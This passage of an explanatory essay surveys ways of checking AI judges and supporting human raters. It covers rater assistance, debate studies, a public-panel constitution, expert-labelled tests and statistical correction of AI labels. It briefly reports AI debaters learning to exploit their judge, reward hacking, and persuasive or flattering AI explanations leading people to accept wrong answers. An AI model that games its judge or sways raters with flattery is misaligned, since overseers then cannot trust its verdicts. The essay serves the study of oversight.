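This got 89.3% of the sentences right, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone and 80.6% for a majority of people. The researchers chose the 62% cutoff because it worked about as well as any on this data, but a range of other cutoffs also beat the AI alone.

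The gain is small because people decided only 280 of the 1,918 sentences. The AI was wrong on about 125 of the others, so even perfect raters could have raised overall accuracy only to about 93.5%. If an AI makes the same mistake in nearly every run, its answer will look confident, so under this arrangement no person will see the mistake.

### Helping the rater

In rater assistance, the AI finds evidence or criticises an answer, but a person still gives the verdict. OpenAI's CriticGPT, from 2024, was an early example. According to Jain and colleagues, CriticGPT did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone.

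Jain and colleagues tested nine forms of help for raters on sentences that were difficult for their AI, with a separate group of about 70 people for each. The AI broke each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. The researchers showed raters different parts of this work.

Search results and quotations worked best. Raters who saw only these got 73.3% right, compared with 69.3% for raters without help. The improvement came on sentences where the AI's hidden verdict was correct, and the evidence did no measurable harm where it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped raters more when the verdict was correct, raising their accuracy to 86%, but made them significantly less accurate when it was wrong. Overall, raters who saw the reasoning and verdict as well were not reliably more accurate than those without help.

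The researchers also combined the two arrangements, letting people who had seen the evidence decide the difficult sentences by majority vote. Accuracy across all the sentences reached 91.3%. This is one of the few experiments in which people and an AI together were more accurate than the AI alone, even though the AI was more accurate than the people.

However, the evidence stopped helping as raters from the same pool gained practice and their accuracy without help rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. Hybridisation still helped, but showing raters everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, now lowered their accuracy. A developer would therefore have to keep testing whether the help still works, as well as testing the raters. People also supplied the correct answers in these experiments, though they were more careful than the raters.

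Other experiments have found the same over-reliance. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had 320 people predict whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw an AI's prediction, and some also saw an explanation in neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive language. The explanations made people follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong, and did not make their predictions more accurate. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a rater who is "spoon-fed" a persuasive answer might always defer to the AI, which would defeat the purpose of having a rater.

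### Debate before a non-expert

Debate tries to prevent this by giving the rater an argument against the AI as well:

1. The developer assigns two AIs opposite answers to a question.
2. They argue for several rounds, and each can attack the other's claims.
3. A judge who knows less than they do, either a person or a weaker AI, picks the answer that seems right.

The hope behind debate is that lies are harder to defend than the truth when an equally capable opponent is looking for them. An AI arguing that ibuprofen is safe with warfarin would have to answer an opponent who could point to the bleeding risk. Debate is usually compared with a setup in which the judge questions a single adviser, who argues for an answer that is right half the time.

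Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate and a single adviser with 68 people who judged whether claims about COVID-19 were true. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half held sceptical ones. Debate between two copies of GPT-4o raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. With a single adviser, accuracy went from 61.4% to 60.0%. People with mainstream views changed from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of sessions with a single adviser.

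A newer study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), used stronger debaters and less familiar subjects. The researchers wrote questions about ten scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life, had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides, and arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the subject. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser made no significant difference. Groups whose members' votes carried different weights did best, rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. The five experiments had 507 participants in all, so each figure comes from a fairly small group, and 57.6% is not far above a coin toss.

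Debate had mixed results with AI judges. In one setting, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. Adding more AI judges did not significantly help. A developer therefore can't assume that debate would still work if an AI replaced the non-expert.

Carro and colleagues' review of earlier work suggests that debate helps mainly when the debaters know something the judge does not. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), techniques such as jargon and padding moved 369 people's verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards whichever side used them. Carro and colleagues' review also cites one 2026 experiment in which training through debate reduced reward hacking compared with ordinary AI feedback, and another in which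 the debaters learned to exploit their judge.

All of these questions had a right answer, so researchers could count how often debate led people to it. Nobody could do that for a debate between two AIs about whether to print a slur in a song lyric.

### Rules from a public panel

For contested limits, a representative group can write the rules and leave an AI judge to apply them. Anthropic and a non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project, tried this in 2023. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe how it worked:

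1. The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population by age, gender, income and region, and who had at least heard of generative AI.
2. Participants voted on statements about how a chatbot should behave and could add their own. They cast 38,252 votes.
3. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and anything that training could not achieve, which left 275 statements.
4. Software divided the participants into two groups with similar opinions, and the researchers kept the statements with the most support across both.
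5. They merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions to a judge, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful".
6. They trained one model on these principles and another on Anthropic's own, keeping everything else the same.

The score in step 4 is the share of one group that accepts the statement multiplied by the share of the other group that does. A statement that 95% of one group and 80% of the other accept scores 0.76, above the cutoff of 0.723. If 99% and 60% accept it, it scores 0.59 and fails, even if the first group is much larger. Caputo objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule. This is true within each group, but multiplying the shares gives a large dissenting group something close to a veto.

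About half of the public's ideas overlapped with Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The two models did equally well on tests of knowledge and maths, and people who compared them found little difference. The publicly guided model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. But Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether it followed its principles.

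The procedure keeps only what people agree on, so it also leaves out the questions that most need a representative group. If 65% of each group would print the slur and 35% would mask it, printing scores 0.42 and masking 0.12, so neither becomes a rule. The panel also didn't say how to settle conflicts between its rules. One rule favours clear and concise answers, and another favours the response least likely to let someone come to harm through inaction. These two rules favour different warfarin warnings, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such trade-offs to the model.

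An AI also decides what the public's words mean. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) compares newer models by having GPT-5.2 rank their answers against each of the 75 principles that came out of this process. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that such rules can be ambiguous and that Constitutional AI has no explicit step for checking whether a rule applies to a case. *Living constitutions* (2026) proposes repeatedly drafting, testing and revising the rules with public participation, which would at least let people object to a judge's interpretation.

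A representative sample may not be enough to make the rules legitimate. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) argues that Anthropic showed that public participation is feasible, but that only democratic authorisation can give the principles legitimacy. Anthropic chose the method and the cutoff, and was free to ignore the result. In Coyne's terms, a panel has authority only if the developer has agreed to be bound by it.

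### Testing a judge on items that experts have labelled

A developer can test whether an AI judge is accurate enough to exercise its own judgement by having specialists label some items, hiding them among the rest and counting the judge's mistakes on them. This is the best check available for drug interactions, provided the labelled items include questions that lay raters get wrong.

A small test gives only a rough estimate of a judge's accuracy. If a judge is right 90% of the time, its score on 100 items could easily be anywhere from 84% to 96%. Such a test will also usually miss a rare trick that fools the judge, though a policy may still learn to use it during training.

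The score also applies only to the instructions and the kind of items in the test. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) varied the worked examples in a judge's prompt and had it mark the same answers each time. When most of the examples were acceptances, the judge accepted far more answers than people did, which inflated measured accuracy on one test by 26.8 percentage points. A similar majority of rejections among the examples had no such effect. The paper recommends balancing the examples and rechecking the judge against people for each new kind of data.

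Experts can't help check a judgement when their values lead them to disagree about it. For example, the three psychiatrists who scored the same chatbot answers so differently could not have supplied a single set of correct scores.

### Asking raters whether they endorse a reversal

When an AI judge disagrees with its raters, it is correcting them if they would endorse its verdict once they knew and understood more. So a developer could show raters the judge's reasons for reversing their verdict and ask whether they now agree. This check is attractive because it leaves the final decision to the raters.

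Rahman and colleagues' sessions with a single adviser show how well such a test might work. In 223 of them, the adviser argued against the person's first answer. People came round to the adviser's view 75% of the time when it was right and 51% of the time when it was wrong. Endorsement is therefore only weak evidence that a reversal is correct.

In the earlier example, two judges each reversed 200 ratings. One made 160 correct reversals and the other made 60. At these rates, raters would endorse 70% of the good judge's reversals and 58% of the bad judge's, so a developer who required majority approval would pass both.

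The developer could do better by planting some reversals known to be right or wrong, measuring how often raters endorse each kind, and using those rates to estimate how many of the judge's own reversals are right. If raters endorsed exactly 75% of right reversals and 51% of wrong ones, a 70% endorsement rate for the judge's reversals would imply that about 80% of them were right. But with only 200 reversals, that estimate could be off by about 26 percentage points in either direction. The test can also count correct reversals as wrong, since people rejected a quarter of them.

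Raters do not seem to learn which advisers to trust just by dealing with them. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students answer questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discuss five of them with an AI. The AI always argued for the right answer with some students and for the wrong answer with others. Students who learned the correct answer after each conversation came to rely on the accurate AI much more than the inaccurate one (67% against 21%). Without this feedback, the inaccurate AI persuaded students 48% of the time and the accurate one 38%, a difference that was not significant. Of the persuasive strategies examined, flattery was most strongly associated with success.

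AI-written explanations can sway people even on matters of common sense. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) found that such explanations considerably influenced people's judgements of what was plausible in ordinary situations.

These results suggest how to make the test less flawed. Raters should see a pharmacist's note or the original sources instead of the judge's own argument, since Jain and colleagues found that evidence misled people less than reasoning and verdicts did. If raters need to hear an argument, they should also hear the opposing one. They should regularly find out, on items with known answers, whether the reversals they endorsed were right. This feedback requires expert labels, so the raters' endorsements can't replace them.

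### Correcting many AI labels with a few human ones

A developer may have thousands of AI labels and only a few hundred careful human ones. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare ways of combining them. One is prediction-powered inference, which measures the judge's average bias on the items that people have also labelled and subtracts it:

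corrected average = judge's average on the large set − average of (judge − human) on the small set

Suppose an AI judge prefers a new chatbot to an old one in 70% of 10,000 comparisons. On another 200 comparisons, drawn at random from the same source, the judge favours the new chatbot 12 percentage points more often than careful human raters do. Subtracting those 12 points from 70% gives a corrected figure of 58%.

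The AI labels help more when the judge disagrees with people on fewer individual items. If the judge and the human raters disagree on 20% of the 200 items, the margin of error is about 6 points, compared with about 7 using the human labels alone. If they disagree on 12%, the smallest share possible with a 12-point bias, the margin falls to about 4.6. A refinement of the method gives the AI labels less weight when they are uninformative, so that with enough data they can't make the estimate worse. The method works badly with very few human labels, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) sets a minimum of 15 for its software.

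This is useful for evaluating a finished chatbot, but training needs a label for each pair, and the method corrects only the average without showing which of the 10,000 verdicts were wrong. A judge that wrongly favoured A in half the cases and B in the other half would have an average bias of zero, so the correction would leave every mistake in place.

The method also treats the human labels as correct, so where raters share a mistake that the judge avoids, it counts the difference as the judge's bias and subtracts it. This is the right result when the judge is meant to record the raters' preferences. But to check a judge that is meant to exercise its own judgement, a developer needs the small set of labels to come from people who know the answer.

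### Who checks the standard?

All three checks measure the judge against a person's standard: that of a specialist, a rater who has seen the reasons, or a careful human labeller. This causes little difficulty for drug interactions, since pharmacists have evidence that doesn't depend on the judge, but on questions of value it seems to lead to a regress. A developer who doesn't know how much risk to accept for a shorter answer has nothing to check the judge's verdict against, and if a second judge or a panel checks it, someone has to say what makes them right. If the developer did know exactly, they could write that down and would need the judge only to save time.

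One reply is that many apparent questions of value are really questions of fact or taste. A developer can split an answer into its qualities and send the factual ones to people who can check them. For matters of taste, the developer can ask readers, because their own preferences are the standard. The regress then applies only to the remaining judgements, such as the weight of 2.7 in the warfarin example.

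A judge must pass a test on clear cases, but passing isn't enough reason to trust it with the rest. Almost everyone agrees, for example, that a chatbot shouldn't encourage a suicidal person to die. A judge that has learned what people would say gets such cases right as easily as one that has learned what they would want on reflection. The two differ on the unclear cases, which the test leaves out. People are probably least consistent in borderline cases, but mistakes there can still matter a great deal. The psychiatrists disagreed about how to answer people at risk of suicide.

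A third reply is that people can recognise a good reason they would not have thought of. If so, they can check a judge without having the complete standard, as a reader can see a gap in an argument without being able to fill it. Debate depends on this ability. But in Rahman and colleagues' sessions with one adviser, which covered questions of fact, people accepted a wrong reversal about half the time. For questions of value, nobody has an answer key for measuring how often people recognise the better reason.

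Raters could also ask what would make an AI judge trustworthy instead of verifying every verdict. Scientists rely on results they have never replicated, and officials use discretion when a rule doesn't fit a case. People accept this because the scientists and officials behave fairly predictably and others can challenge and correct them. An AI judge might earn similar trust. This doesn't require a full theory of value, but it still requires a standard, because a judge can be predictably wrong and people can't correct a mistake they don't recognise.

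An AI judge is easier to check on contested limits, such as whether chatbots print slurs, when a panel has the authority to set them. The panel's decision does not have to match some further standard, any more than a legislature's does when it sets a speed limit. Checking the judge then means comparing its verdicts with what the panel decided. The panel can also look at a sample of the verdicts and change the rule if it dislikes the results.

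Someone still has to decide which questions go to the panel, who sits on it and whether its decisions bind the company. Coyne suggests applying his three roles again to conflicts between qualities, asking whether the developer's view, the evidence or a representative group should settle them. But if nobody has the authority to answer that, it remains unsettled who decides. In the experiment with 1,002 Americans, the developer and its partner had that authority.
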